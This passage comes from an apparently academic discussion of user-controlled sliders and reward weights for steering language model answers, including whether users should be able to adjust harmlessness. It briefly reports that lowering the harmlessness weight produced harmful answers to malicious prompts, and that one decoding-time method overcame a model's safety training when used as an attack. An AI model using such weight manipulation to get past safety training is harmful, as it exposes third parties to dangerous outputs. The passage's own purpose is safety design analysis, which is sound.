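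The participants also never saw their importance ratings change an answer. Someone who moves a slider and reads the result can correct a bad first guess. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 11 of 12 people preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as warmth or formality. They still had to learn what the positions meant. One participant tried the maximum first, because the values in between meant little until they knew the limit. Users also often didn't know which qualities to control.

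Recent studies of this kind mostly concern style. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 people adjusted the complexity of answers with a five-point slider, and *DimSteer* (2026), also with 16 people, compares continuous controls for writing style with ordinary prompting. A reward weight is harder to judge from a single answer than these controls, which each set the level of one quality. The weight sets how much of one quality to give up for another, but the user sees only the resulting level.

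### From one request to the next

Saving a weight on a settings page assumes that the user wants the same trade-off for every prompt. People's general preferences do seem to last. For *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants reread instructions they had written for an AI about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. That figure may be somewhat too high, since it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words.

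The weights behind people's ratings were less steady. Chen and colleagues found that, for most features of a response, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Participants rewarded length more when their prompts were long or the topic was controversial, and they penalised refusals less on controversial topics. A person can therefore consistently want "concise answers" even though the weight they give to length changes from one conversation to the next.

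*VeriPlan* (2025), a study of a planning tool with a slider for how strictly each rule applies, also found that the usefulness of adjustable weights depended on context. Seven participants found the sliders particularly useful for tasks such as event planning, where priorities often change. Participants considered them less relevant for tasks with stricter rules, such as hospital navigation. One person set two patient safety rules to 100% and a third rule to 70%, so that only the third was negotiable. Users can reset the weights for each request as their priorities change, but that takes effort, and adding a sentence to the prompt may be easier.

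### Equal steps, unequal changes

Even a user who knows what they want may find that equal changes to a weight have unequal effects, partly because of arithmetic. When two weights add up to one, the trade-off rate is their ratio, so moving the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the rate from 1 to 1.5, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 4 to 9. Directions are also uneven, though in a different way. Turning Wang and colleagues' direction away from verbosity in steps of 15 degrees raises the penalty per point of verbosity from 0 to 0.27, 0.58 and 1.

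Equal changes in weight can also have unequal effects because of the responses available to the model. In the DeAL experiment, removing the first quarter of the weight from harmlessness made 11% more of the ordinary responses helpful and produced no harmful responses to the malicious prompts. Removing the second quarter made another 14% helpful, but it also made 23% of the responses to malicious prompts harmful. A user who liked the result of the first step would have no warning of the harm from the second, especially if they had tested only ordinary questions.

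A developer could measure the results at many settings and respace the slider so that each step adds the same amount of helpfulness on average. The steps in harmlessness would still be unequal, and so would the steps for any particular prompt. Without a KL penalty, respacing the slider also wouldn't let users get the partial answer to the borderline request, because no weight selects it.

### Whether harmlessness should be adjustable

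Huang and colleagues argue for broad user control because they think alignment objectives are neither fixed nor universal. In their view, a developer who builds in one set of principles hinders applications that need others. With all the weight on harmlessness, their system gave helpful answers to 23% of ordinary prompts, compared with 33% for the unmodified model, so a user with a legitimate question has reason to want a different balance.

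The objection is that lowering the weight on harmlessness may hurt people other than the user who chose it. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request scores that produce harmful responses. They say all methods of this type have this problem, and they call for additional checks and filters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own method. When they used it to attack a safety-trained model, it overcame the training in all four examples they tried. They did not consider this a threat to commercial models at the time, because no provider gave users full access to the model's token probabilities.

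The two positions conflict less if "harmlessness" is split into separate scores. A single score may cover profanity in a story, frank advice about the user's own health, and instructions for a weapon, so changing its weight makes the model stricter or looser on all three. Users have a good claim to control profanity and a fair claim to control health advice, since they bear most of the consequences. That reasoning doesn't extend to weapon instructions, which put other people at risk who can't set the weight.

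Limiting the slider's range is not enough to enforce that distinction. Wang and colleagues trained their model only on directions between ignoring verbosity and penalising it as heavily as they rewarded helpfulness, which is a sensible range for that attribute. For harmlessness, however, a minimum weight does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In Huang and colleagues' test, a weight of 0.75 prevented every harmful response and a weight of 0.5 did not, but another model or set of prompts could need a higher weight. A developer can instead keep severe harms out of the weighted sum, using a separate filter or a threshold like Llama 2-Chat's, and use the user's weights to choose among the responses that pass.
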